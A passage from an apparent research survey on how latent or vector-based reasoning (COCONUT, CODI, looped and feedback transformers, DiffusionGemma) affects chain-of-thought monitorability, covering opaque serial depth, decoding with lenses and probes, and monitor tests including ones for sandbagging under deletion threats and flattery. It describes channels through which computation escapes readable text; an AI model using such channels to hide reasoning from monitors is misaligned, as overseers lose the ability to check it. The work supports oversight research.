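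Their rule is that a point counts as readable only if it is "rooted in natural language," which has three requirements:

1. The model learned to produce human-understandable material at that point in pretraining. This includes code and images as well as text.
2. The outputs are still limited to the tokens whose meanings came from pretraining, apart from a few markers that people have defined, such as the end of a text.
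3. Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

They add, mainly for clarity, that training must not send an error signal backward through the tokens. When a model picks one token from its list of probabilities, that choice normally stops the error signal from later passes from reaching earlier ones. If it could get through, training could turn the tokens into a code that is useful to the next pass but means nothing to people.

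Ordinary reinforcement learning and training on another model's answers don't change whether a point counts as readable. Inventing new tokens for the model to think with does, because pretraining gave those tokens no meaning. The third requirement rules out a workaround in which a developer takes a model that reasons in vectors and has a natural language autoencoder translate each vector into text and back. The system would appear to think in English, but if the text is long enough to reproduce the vectors almost perfectly, the system works just as before.

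Sheffield and colleagues also simplify the circuit. Each operation can be any function that takes two 32-bit numbers and returns a single 32-bit number, so multiplying two inputs by fixed weights, adding them and applying ReLU counts as one step. With this and other shortcuts, they get a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B, less than half of DeepMind's 4,490 for the same model. The gap comes only from how depth is counted, so figures from the two papers aren't comparable.

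### A formula for a standard transformer

For a transformer in which every layer attends to the whole text, the depth under Redwood's rules is roughly

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the width and $S$ is the length of the text in tokens. The four width terms come from the layer's large matrix multiplications: making the queries, keys and values, combining the outputs of the heads, and going into and out of the MLP. The length term comes from adding up values across the text. The 17 covers smaller operations and assumes typical sizes for the heads and the MLP. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, very close to the detailed count.

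Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text length of 131,072 tokens. Since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$ and $131{,}072 = 2^{17}$, the depth is

$$60 \times (4 \times 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

Doubling the length of the text would add only 60 steps, and doubling the width would add 240. Looping the same layers four times before each token would multiply the depth by four, while reasoning in vectors for 1,000 steps would multiply it by 1,000:

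| Version of the model | Depth |
|---|---|
| Standard, with reasoning in words | 5,160 |
| Same layers looped four times | 20,640 |
| 1,000 steps of reasoning in vectors | 5,160,000 |

The standard model's depth would still be 5,160 if it instead wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning, saved notes as text, or exchanged written messages with other models, because every long path would still pass through words.

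These increases are large compared with recent trends. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that writes a chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters. They estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year. A fourfold increase would take about seven years at that rate, but a developer could get it at once by looping a model four times. A looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one, though, since 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 separate layers.

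The fourfold figure also assumes that information can't pass from later loops back to earlier ones through shared stored keys and values. In one proposed design, an early loop on a new token can read what a later loop stored for the previous token. A path of computation can then run through the loops at one token, return to an early loop at the next, and run through them again. Depth would grow in proportion to the length of the text, even with only a few loops per token.

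This matters for GPT-6 Astra because it reportedly uses looping. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the computation graphs of Astra and the company's other frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra could have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, so they think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Pachocki's statement makes a thousandfold increase look very unlikely, but he didn't say whether OpenAI counts depth over one token or over a whole answer.

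### Two ways to count a recurrent model

DeepMind's formula gives recurrent networks a depth that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth for Mamba that is only moderately higher than a similar transformer's. Both results are valid upper bounds, but they are based on different circuits.

The count in DeepMind's formula follows the state from token to token, the way these models usually run. But in Mamba, each new state is a linear function of the old one, $s_i = A_i s_{i-1} + b_i$, where $b_i$ is what the current token adds. Two updates in a row therefore combine into a single update of the same form:

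$$s_2 = A_2 (A_1 s_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1)\, s_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

A circuit can combine the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while it combines those for tokens 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. Eight tokens take three rounds instead of eight steps, and 131,072 tokens take 17 rounds. This works because $A_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the layer's input and not on the state, so they are all available from the start.

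In Mamba, combining two updates takes little computation because $A_i$ acts on each number in the state separately. In DeltaNet, another recurrent design, $A_i$ mixes the numbers, so each round requires multiplying matrices, which adds further sums. DeltaNet layers therefore add more depth than Mamba layers, though still far less than one step per token.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that recurrent models with linear updates can run at nearly the same depth as transformers. Older recurrent networks, such as gated recurrent units, apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, so their updates don't combine as linear ones do. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, these older networks can't run as efficiently in parallel as transformers.

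Redwood's count is the better guide for Mamba and DeltaNet. DeepMind's definition is based on the shallowest circuit, so it allows the same shortcut. Without the shortcut, a recurrent model reading a million tokens would have a depth in the millions, much like the model above that reasons in vectors for 1,000 steps. But the recurrent model could carry out only a far shorter chain of dependent steps. Counting token by token is a more reasonable starting point for nonlinear recurrent networks.

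### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Two recent open models are much deeper than Redwood's formula predicts from their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues consider one result a real concern and attribute the other to a flaw in their measure.

Kimi K3 gets its extra depth from recurrent layers. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, of which 69 use a recurrent design called Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use attention. If all 93 were ordinary attention layers, Redwood's formula would give a depth of about 8,300 at the model's maximum of roughly a million tokens. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention as a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, because different parts of its memory can fade at different rates.

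Learned weights control what these layers keep, overwrite and forget, so the extra steps could do useful work that nobody can read. Experiments by Merrill and colleagues support that worry. Models with DeltaNet-style updates learned to multiply a long series of matrices, a task that transformers and Mamba failed to learn. Sheffield and colleagues still think Kimi K3 is probably less worrying than a transformer that reached the same depth by stacking more layers.

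DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets its extra depth from a minor calculation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's residual stream is four times the usual width, and a four-by-four matrix mixes its four parts between layers. To keep training stable, each row and column of the matrix has to add up to one. The model therefore runs 20 rounds of the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, each of which rescales the columns and then the rows.

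Sheffield and colleagues count about 100 steps for each use of the algorithm. The model has 61 layers and uses it twice per layer, so

$$61 \times 2 \times 100 = 12{,}200$$

which is most of the model's depth. Yet each use takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be where a model works out a hidden plan. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter, probably because the layer's main computation runs alongside them and is nearly as deep.

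The repeated rescaling may not be necessary, because *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) builds a suitable matrix directly by averaging matrices that only reorder the four parts. Changing the measure could also fix the problem. If each operation could take two 256-bit inputs instead of two 32-bit ones, all 16 numbers would fit into a single operation, though this would require other changes to the definition.

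Sheffield and colleagues would let companies argue for exceptions by disclosing how much computation such a step uses and how many learned parameters it has. That seems reasonable for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but exceptions would be harder to judge if a design's extra steps did some learned computation. A better measure might give less weight to paths with very little computation. The distortion is still small compared with the thousandfold increase from reasoning in vectors.

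### What depth leaves out

The biggest weakness of the measure is that it depends on what counts as readable, and researchers disagree about that. Some models feed a weighted mixture of several tokens into the next pass instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count these mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues wouldn't, because the model never saw such mixtures in pretraining. For the 60-layer model above, 1,000 steps of this kind would mean a depth of 5,160 if the mixtures count as readable and 5.16 million if they don't. Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma has about 1.1 times or 28.6 times the depth of its Gemma 4 counterpart, depending on the same choice.

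Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether an intermediate result lets people answer questions about what the model is doing. Researchers could also paraphrase the result and check whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although unfamiliar phrasing can also cause a drop. Either test could show that a chain of thought is no longer readable, but neither can be run until the model has been trained.

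Redwood's rule omits that check so that companies can apply the rule in advance. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, the gibberish still counts as readable, and the depth stays the same. Text from a model trained to imitate a deeper model's answers also counts as readable, even if the model has picked up habits it couldn't have learned by itself. Sheffield and colleagues decided against requiring reasoning to stay in clear English because that would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look clean, which could make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

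Low depth doesn't guarantee that a model is easy to monitor, either. It limits how many steps a model can take in a row, but doesn't determine how much the model accomplishes in them. Astra, for example, is probably at most two or three times as deep as its predecessor, yet its time horizon on competition math without written reasoning was more than eight times as long.

High depth shows only that a design could compute a lot without writing it down, since a network may not learn to use all the steps available to it. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues want developers to use depth alongside direct tests of monitorability and of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research has proposed that companies report depth, and also wants them to disclose whether their AI agents communicate in vectors.

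Depth can miss that danger because it measures only the longest path. If the models in a group already reason in vectors for a long time, switching their messages from text to vectors may barely increase the depth while greatly increasing how much the group can compute without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total computation that connected models can do without passing through readable text.

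## When reasoning moves from words to vectors

At the end of each pass, a language model produces a vector that reflects everything its layers worked out at that position. The software uses this vector to choose one token, then discards the vector. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 1,536 numbers takes up about 24,600 bits at 16 bits each. Much of the vector may be useless to the next pass, but the difference is large enough that many researchers have looked for ways to carry more of the vector forward. Some of their designs drop written reasoning altogether, while others keep it but do more of the work outside it.

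### Replacing words with vectors

COCONUT, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known design that drops the words. After a marker that opens the reasoning, the model stops choosing tokens, and the last layer's vector becomes the next input:

$$z_k = f(x, z_1, \dots, z_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $f$ is one pass through the network and $z_k$ is the $k$-th reasoning vector. After a fixed number of vectors, often six, a second marker switches the model back to words for its answer. Training starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces one written step at a time with a vector until no written steps remain.

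CODI, from 2025, uses the same loop but passes each vector through a small extra network. It trains one model to solve problems in both words and vectors, and pushes the activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) compared these designs with models that answer at once or reason in words. They used GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, and a Llama model with about 1 billion. They tested the models on math problems from GSM8k-Aug, a set of grade-school word problems, and logic problems from ProsQA, which asks whether an item belongs to a category.

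| Model | Math accuracy | Tokens or vectors per math problem | Logic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no reasoning | 16.8% | 3.2 | 76.0% |
| GPT-2, words | 41.6% | 31.0 | 74.2% |
| GPT-2, COCONUT | 33.1% | 9.2 | 98.0% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.2% | 12.3 | 81.6% |
| Llama, no reasoning | 30.1% | 4.2 | 87.8% |
| Llama, words | 59.4% | 29.7 | 95.2% |
| Llama, COCONUT | 35.7% | 10.2 | 97.6% |
| Llama, CODI | 56.0% | 13.2 | 99.0% |

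In math, the vectors mostly save time. The logic scores look more impressive, but the gain probably came from the training, not the vectors. COCONUT's developers suggested that a vector can hold several possible paths at once, which would let the model search them in parallel. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the reasoning short on logic problems, the vector models almost always gave the same answer, even with no reasoning vectors. They then trained single models that could answer directly, reason in words or reason in vectors, so that all three modes had seen the same data. COCONUT's advantage over answering directly disappeared, and CODI scored within 0.4 percentage points of direct answering.

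### Looping the layers

A looped transformer does its extra computation by repeating some of its layers before it produces each token, instead of adding steps between tokens. Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has two layers that read the input, four that repeat and two that produce the output. Running the four middle layers 32 times gives an effective depth of 132 layers. The model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. Its developers reported that its reasoning scores improved with more loops, up to about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model uses.

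Ouro, also from 2025, used far more data, 7.7 trillion tokens. Its two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. A learned exit gate can stop the loop early on easy tokens.

Both models can still write a chain of thought, so they weaken monitoring less directly than COCONUT does. They weaken it because the model can do more unwritten computation before each written token.

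### Tokens that mean nothing to people

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) had a model reason in tokens that have no meaning as words. They added 64 new tokens to the model's vocabulary and allowed it to reason only in those, using at most 128 per problem.

The new tokens start with random vectors, so the model has to learn a use for them. In the first stage of training, it sees a problem, a written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. Useful information from the written solution can reach the answer only through the new tokens. Next, the model is trained to produce these tokens from the problem alone. After three rounds of this, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good responses.

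An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using an average of 144 tokens for reasoning and response combined. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. On the harder AIME 2025 competition, the scores were 24.4% and 25.6%, and the saving was proportionally smaller, at 3,438 tokens against 9,343.

Ramji and colleagues suggest that people could study these strings as a new form of chain of thought. A monitor can at least record them. The order of the tokens carries information, since shuffling them lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%. But nobody has yet shown what any of the tokens mean, and a monitor with no examples to learn from couldn't do much with them.

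### Sending a vector along with each word

The full-bandwidth transformer is the hardest of these designs to notice from outside, because it writes ordinary text. In a standard transformer, only the chosen token carries results from the top layer back to the bottom. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, sent the last layer's vector back along with the token:

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

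Here $e_t$ is the token's vector, $h_{t-1}$ is the last layer's vector from the previous position, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between zero and one, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore controls how much of each part of the old vector gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation needed to produce a token.

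Transformers train quickly by processing all positions at once. Training is harder here because each position needs the finished result from the one before it. The researchers approximated this feedback with repeated passes. The first pass reads the text normally. The second moves every final vector one position to the right, mixes it with the token there and runs the whole text again in parallel. They added the extra passes only in the last quarter of training.

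The models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the best version scored 73.1% on the GSM8K math test, compared with 68.4% for a standard model trained on the same number of tokens and 70.1% for one trained on a trillion. It beat the trillion-token model on three of four math and coding tests, with training compute equivalent to about 600 billion tokens. Before instruction tuning, the models often wrote shorter reasoning when they used the feedback. Training on ordinary written reasoning, or seeing examples of it, removed much of that effect.

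Wang and colleagues warn that the feedback makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder. The change is drastic in principle, because information can now pass from the first generated token to the last in a form people can't read, but its effect may be modest so far. When the researchers rebuilt the model's stored keys and values from the text alone, using three parallel passes, the model chose the same next token 99.88% of the time. This suggests that a network three times as deep, given the same text, could do almost everything the model was doing. However, the test covered only four solutions, averaging 420 tokens each. Training had also never used more than three passes, so a model trained with longer feedback could behave differently.

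The same weights also work with the feedback switched off, so developers can easily measure how much the hidden channel contributes. In the best version, turning the feedback on raised the GSM8K score from 68.1% to 70.7%. If this gap grew from one model to the next, it would be a warning sign, particularly on tasks related to sabotage or deception.

### What lenses, probes and patching recover

The most detailed attempts to decode reasoning vectors have used CODI. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested a 1-billion-parameter version on three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then every member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. A logit lens showed 8 at the third reasoning vector and 16 at the fifth.

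The researchers then used patching to check whether the model relied on those two vectors. Accuracy didn't change when they replaced the vectors with averages from problems that had the same intermediate values, but it fell when the averages came from problems with different values. Changing the fifth vector sometimes produced the answer that the new value implied, far more often than using a random vector did. But the vectors held only part of the calculation. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the prompt, the model almost never got the answer right, and restoring the original vectors raised accuracy to only about 20%, compared with 55% normally.

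Other work on CODI broadly agrees. *Scratchpad Thinking* (Goyal, Peters and colleagues, 2025) found that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) applied lenses, probes and patching to chains of arithmetic. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, it found that CODI represented intermediate values when a task had fewer than three steps.

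Lenses can give unexpected results on these vectors. The forum post *latent reasoning sprint 1* reports that a tuned lens trained on CODI's reasoning vectors did worse than one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because the reasoning vectors stay close to the vectors for words. Its sequel, *latent reasoning sprint 2*, found that the lens trained on CODI's vectors failed on activations from outside CODI.

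Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested decoding on a much larger scale. They translated each vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched these for the numbers in a known correct solution, in a workable order. For COCONUT on GPT-2, they found the original solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. This rose to 65% when they accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when they also counted numbers from the question as found. The other three models reached 65% to 71% when numbers from the question counted, but only 8% to 17% when they didn't. The search matched solutions from unrelated problems at most 8% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the results.

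A safety team usually wouldn't have the correct solution, so the researchers built a second method that guesses a step from the decoded numbers and tests the guess by changing a number in the prompt. If a vector holds 3 + 5, changing the 5 to a 6 should turn the decoded 8 into a 9. For COCONUT on GPT-2, the method verified a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three.

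The method's success rate was up to 62 percentage points lower when the model's answer was wrong. This is a problem for oversight because wrong answers most need explaining, though a missing chain might still be a useful sign that something had gone wrong. The success rate for COCONUT was also up to 49 points lower on the larger Llama model than on GPT-2, while the rate for CODI changed little with model size.

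These results are encouraging, but they cover only very small models doing arithmetic. COCONUT and CODI learned their vectors from written solutions, so it isn't surprising that the vectors resemble written steps. Both research teams warn that models trained without written solutions could be harder to interpret.

Huginn is a better test, since it learned to loop during pretraining and nobody tied its loops to written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Wenquan Lu and colleagues tracked how highly Huginn ranked intermediate and final results as it looped through arithmetic problems. They found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning, and the readings depended heavily on the layer and the type of lens. Extra loops also improved accuracy much less than written reasoning did. The lenses may have missed a hidden calculation, or Huginn may have done little step-by-step reasoning.

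### Are vectors harder to monitor?

A monitor doesn't need to decode every step if it can still detect the behavior that matters. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* by comparing versions of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model that answer at once, reason in words, or reason in vectors. The versions that reason in vectors used either CODI or SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into a written step.

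The researchers tested whether a model's reliance on a hint could be detected. They added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and counted the model as relying on it only if the hint changed the model's answer to the suggested one. The suggested answer was always correct, so a model that gave it might have solved the problem without the hint, whereas repeating a wrong answer would have made the reliance obvious. Adding the hint lowered the math accuracy of the released CODI and SIM-CoT models from about 56% to about 30%, so the researchers fine-tuned every model to use hints.

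They then tried several monitors. A prompted language model, with no special training, read the written reasoning. Fine-tuned classifiers read the visible text or a logit-lens translation of the vectors. A probe read the activations at the answer tokens. The scores below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The scores for the familiar datasets are calculated from the researchers' scores on new datasets and the changes they report.

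| Model | Classifier on visible text, math | Probe, math | Probe, new math data | Probe, general questions | Probe, new general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On math, the probe worked about equally well on all four models. A classifier that read the logit-lens translations also scored 0.89 on both vector models, close to the 0.92 for written reasoning. SIM-CoT's own decoder didn't help, and on general questions it produced nearly the same uninformative phrase for every vector.

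Written reasoning helped reveal reliance on the hint in math problems because it often contradicted the answer. The last calculation disagreed with the answer 79% of the time when the model had relied on the hint, and 4% of the time otherwise. On general questions, the model could usually write a plausible case for whatever the hint suggested, and the mismatch rates were 26% with reliance on the hint and 7% without it. When the researchers forced a mismatch by swapping in reasoning from other questions, the text classifier's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

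Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in this setup, the task and the monitor's access to internals matter more than whether the reasoning is written or latent. This fits the scores on familiar data, but it is weak evidence about larger models that reason in vectors for a long time. The probe did as well on models with no reasoning at all, so the test mostly measures something visible when the model answers, and the monitor doesn't have to find a plan that took many steps to work out. Earlier studies found that removing the reasoning vectors doesn't hurt accuracy on general questions, so the half of the experiment that uses such questions may hardly involve latent reasoning.

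However, the probe's score fell more on the two vector models when the general questions changed. It dropped by 0.17 on CODI and 0.25 on SIM-CoT, but by only about 0.05 on the other two models. The SIM-CoT probe ended up close to guessing. A monitor that fails on unfamiliar questions isn't much use after release, but with only two vector models, the larger drops could be due to how those models were trained.

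The monitors also differ in whether they need labeled examples. The prompted language model scored 0.88 on written math reasoning without any, while the probe and the classifiers all trained on known cases of hint use. Readable reasoning has its clearest advantage with kinds of misbehavior that no one has thought of, since there are no labeled examples of them. Bakker and Anwar distinguish reasoning that lacks the relevant information from reasoning that contains it in a form people can't easily understand. Vector reasoning may not lose the information, but it does create the second problem, and a probe solves it only for behaviors someone has already defined.

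### Will leading models switch?

Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025) gives six arguments for expecting AIs to switch to long, unreadable reasoning, often called neuralese, and seven against. Arike reached no confident view, though he thought transformers were somewhat more likely to last than prediction market odds implied.

The basic argument for switching from words to vectors is that words discard information. A model that can reason in both can do everything a model limited to words can do. Training might also find good multi-step methods more easily in a network's weights than in sequences of words. Some people report thinking without words, but Arike notes that others rely on them heavily, so he lists the analogy to human thought both for and against the switch.

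One argument against a move to vectors is that human writing provides an enormous amount of reasoning in words to train on, and there is no similar collection of reasoning in vectors. A model also has to produce emails, essays and code, so reasoning in a very different form would add a translation step. Developers and customers use readable reasoning to fix prompts and catch misuse, and it has obvious value for safety. Arike doubts that safety alone would stop companies from switching if vectors made models much more capable.

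Engineering problems have probably mattered most. Feeding vectors from one position to the next stops a transformer from training on all positions at once, and researchers have struggled for 30 years to train recurrent networks stably. Deeper computation also makes each batch take longer, so a training run gets through fewer batches in a given time. But Arike pointed to active research on these problems and to the growing share of compute that companies use for post-training, where recurrent models have less of a disadvantage.

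Work in 2026 has weakened the engineering objections. Parallel passes let researchers train feedback models without going through the text one position at a time. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 60 million to 778 million parameters with a simpler form of the same feedback. With plenty of data for their size, these models reached the same loss, or prediction error, with up to 48% less compute than training a standard transformer of that size for longer. When data was scarce, they needed more compute.

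If developers can choose the model's size, a standard transformer about 1.2 times as large reaches a slightly lower loss than a model with feedback for the same training compute, according to the scaling law that Huang and colleagues fitted. But the larger model costs more to run each time someone uses it, so a company with many users might prefer feedback even if it isn't the best way to use training compute.

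Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, took the idea further in December. Every attention and MLP step in their models can read the outputs of its own layer and all deeper ones at the previous token. Their largest model, with 4 billion parameters, raised average accuracy on 17 tests from 45.1% to 47.0% with about 1.1% more computation per generated token. In a model with eight blocks of layers, feedback from the seventh block worked better than feedback from the last. A monitor that read only the final vector of such a model would miss much of what passes between tokens.

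None of this shows that a leading model reasons mainly in vectors. Looping is closer to commercial use. Xiong and colleagues describe Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini as running its middle layers three times per token, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops too. Looping and feedback avoid most of Arike's objections to a switch, because the model still learns from human text and writes reasoning that customers can read. A company could add either one for a gain of a few percent without deciding to give up readable reasoning, and its transcripts would look much the same.

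## Reading the reasoning of a text diffusion model

Most of the models in these decoding experiments are small and do arithmetic. DiffusionGemma has 25.2 billion parameters and can write a chain of thought in ordinary English, but it also passes vectors from one generation step to the next. In June 2026, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of whether people can still follow its reasoning. They compared it with the Gemma 4 model it was developed from. The two models share a transformer design and differ mainly in how they generate text, although DiffusionGemma also had further training.

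### From random tokens to text

Diffusion models first became popular for making images. They start with random noise and remove it over many steps. Words don't vary continuously the way pixel values do, so DiffusionGemma starts with random tokens instead, as Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes.

The model works on a canvas of 256 positions and fills each one with a random token from its vocabulary. It then repeats these steps:

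1. The transformer reads the whole canvas and gives every position a probability for each possible token.
2. The software draws a candidate token for every position.
3. It keeps the candidates at the positions where the model is most certain, up to a fixed limit on total uncertainty, and puts new random tokens everywhere else.

Attention runs in both directions across the canvas. At each step, the software chooses again which tokens to keep, so no token is final until the last step. The software runs up to 48 steps but averages about 12, because it stops early once the predictions are confident and no longer changing.

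For a longer answer, DiffusionGemma adds the finished canvas to the text and starts a new canvas. It rereads the finished canvas as plain tokens, so no vectors carry over to the new one. The model is therefore still autoregressive from one canvas to the next.

The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) says the developers started with Gemma 4's trained weights. They replaced a random share of the tokens in each training passage with other tokens and trained the model to recover the originals. A second stage used reinforcement learning to improve the answers and reduce the number of steps. The two stages together used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

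DiffusionGemma is faster than Gemma 4 but less capable. For a single user, it writes about 1,479 tokens per second, compared with 303 for Gemma 4 with its own speed-up technique. On the AIME 2026 math competition, it scores 69.1%, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4.

### The vectors between steps

Drawing one token at each position throws away the model's other guesses. The draws are also independent, so neighboring tokens may not fit together. To keep more of the information, DiffusionGemma turns its predictions at each position into a vector:

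$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

Here $\ell^t$ holds the scores for every token at step $t$, and $\tau_t$ is the temperature, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over the steps. The matrix $W_E$ has a row $e(v)$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, which is the vector the model uses when it reads that token. If a position has a 70% chance of "red" and a 30% chance of "blue", its vector is $0.7\,e(\text{red}) + 0.3\,e(\text{blue})$. A small extra network adjusts this vector, and the next step adds it to the vector for whatever token is now on the canvas.

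The formula pulls the vectors toward word meanings because each one is a weighted average of the vectors for real tokens, with the likeliest tokens counting most. COCONUT passes on the last layer's raw vector, which can point in any direction. The formula doesn't guarantee that the vectors are readable, because a pattern of tiny probabilities spread across the vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens could carry information unrelated to the likely words.

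Whether these vectors count as readable makes an enormous difference to opaque serial depth, the longest run of computation between readable points. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds for a text of 256,000 tokens:

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

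The last figure assumes the model runs all 48 steps. It usually stops after 12 to 16, so Engels and colleagues put its usual depth at about a third of that figure, which is still many times the depth of Gemma 4. The depth counts for both models are also too high, because the counting program includes a sorting step that only makes the mixture-of-experts layers run faster. Gemma 4 31B, which doesn't use experts, has a counted depth of only 13,750.

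### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

To test how much the model relies on unlikely tokens, the researchers removed nearly all the information about them. At every position and step, they kept the probabilities of the most likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. They then ran the altered model on coding problems, competition math and graduate-level science questions.

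Keeping only the top eight tokens, or only tokens with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the normal model's scores. A follow-up, *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning*, found that performance drops little even with only the top token, and that most of the loss in the original experiment came from a side effect of the sampling method. It also found rare cases in which the model used the extra information in the vectors.

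This is strong evidence that the model does little hidden reasoning in the vectors on ordinary benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about unusual tasks, because an average score can stay the same while a few kinds of problem get much harder, and a safety team would care most about those problems.

The test also shows only that a few tokens are enough, not that they mean what they appear to mean. To examine the tokens themselves, Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts that real users had written to chatbots, with up to four canvases per answer and all 48 steps. They then compared each likely token with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched the final token at its own position or up to ten places away, or if it was among the 50 tokens closest in meaning to one of those final tokens.

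With the 3% cutoff, this explained more than 85% of the tokens even in the earliest steps, so the vectors mostly contained guesses about what the text would say. The definition of a match is broad, but a random token would rarely match, because 21 positions with 50 similar tokens each cover only about 1,000 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Very common words could match by chance more often.

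The top-eight version looked worse, especially in later steps, when the model often gives nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry hidden reasoning. The 3% cutoff removes them without lowering the scores.

This is the argument for counting the vectors as readable and using the ratio of 1.1. Engels and colleagues say it isn't conclusive. Even ordinary written reasoning can mislead, and they think the risk of wrongly treating a translated vector as harmless is greater.

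### Can a monitor use the finished text?

The researchers also ran the public part of OpenAI's monitorability tests, with a monitor that read both the reasoning and the answer. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored similarly.

However, only half of the 12 datasets gave a usable comparison. Engels and colleagues dropped five because at least one of the models didn't react enough to the researchers' change. These covered hints on AIME problems, advice that might depend on a user's background, two tests of flattery, and one test of whether a model deliberately fails questions about dangerous weapons when threatened with deletion. They dropped a sixth, which tests whether a model lies about having read a missing chart, because DiffusionGemma never lied. That left four datasets with hints or opinions added to the questions, and two that check whether the reasoning mentions a theorem the solution needs.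 The comparison therefore provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test, and the researchers could not make the lengths equal. Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, so this probably counted against DiffusionGemma. Spreading its answers over many canvases worked in its favor, because reasoning can pass from one canvas to the next only through finished text. On the seven benchmarks the technical report uses to compare models' answer lengths, DiffusionGemma's answers average 4,001 tokens, or about 16 canvases. The result could be worse on a test with reasoning that fits on one canvas, or for a future model with a much larger canvas.

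DiffusionGemma can also generate text from left to right with the same weights. In that mode, it scores 84.2% on AIME 2026, much closer to Gemma 4's score. Running the monitorability tests in both modes would separate the effect of diffusion from the effect of the extra training.

### How the model fills in its canvas

Engels and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. Variable transparency is whether people can understand snapshots of a model's state, such as the tokens on the canvas halfway through generation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output. DiffusionGemma does well on variable transparency, but algorithmic transparency is harder because any token can change at any step in response to any other.

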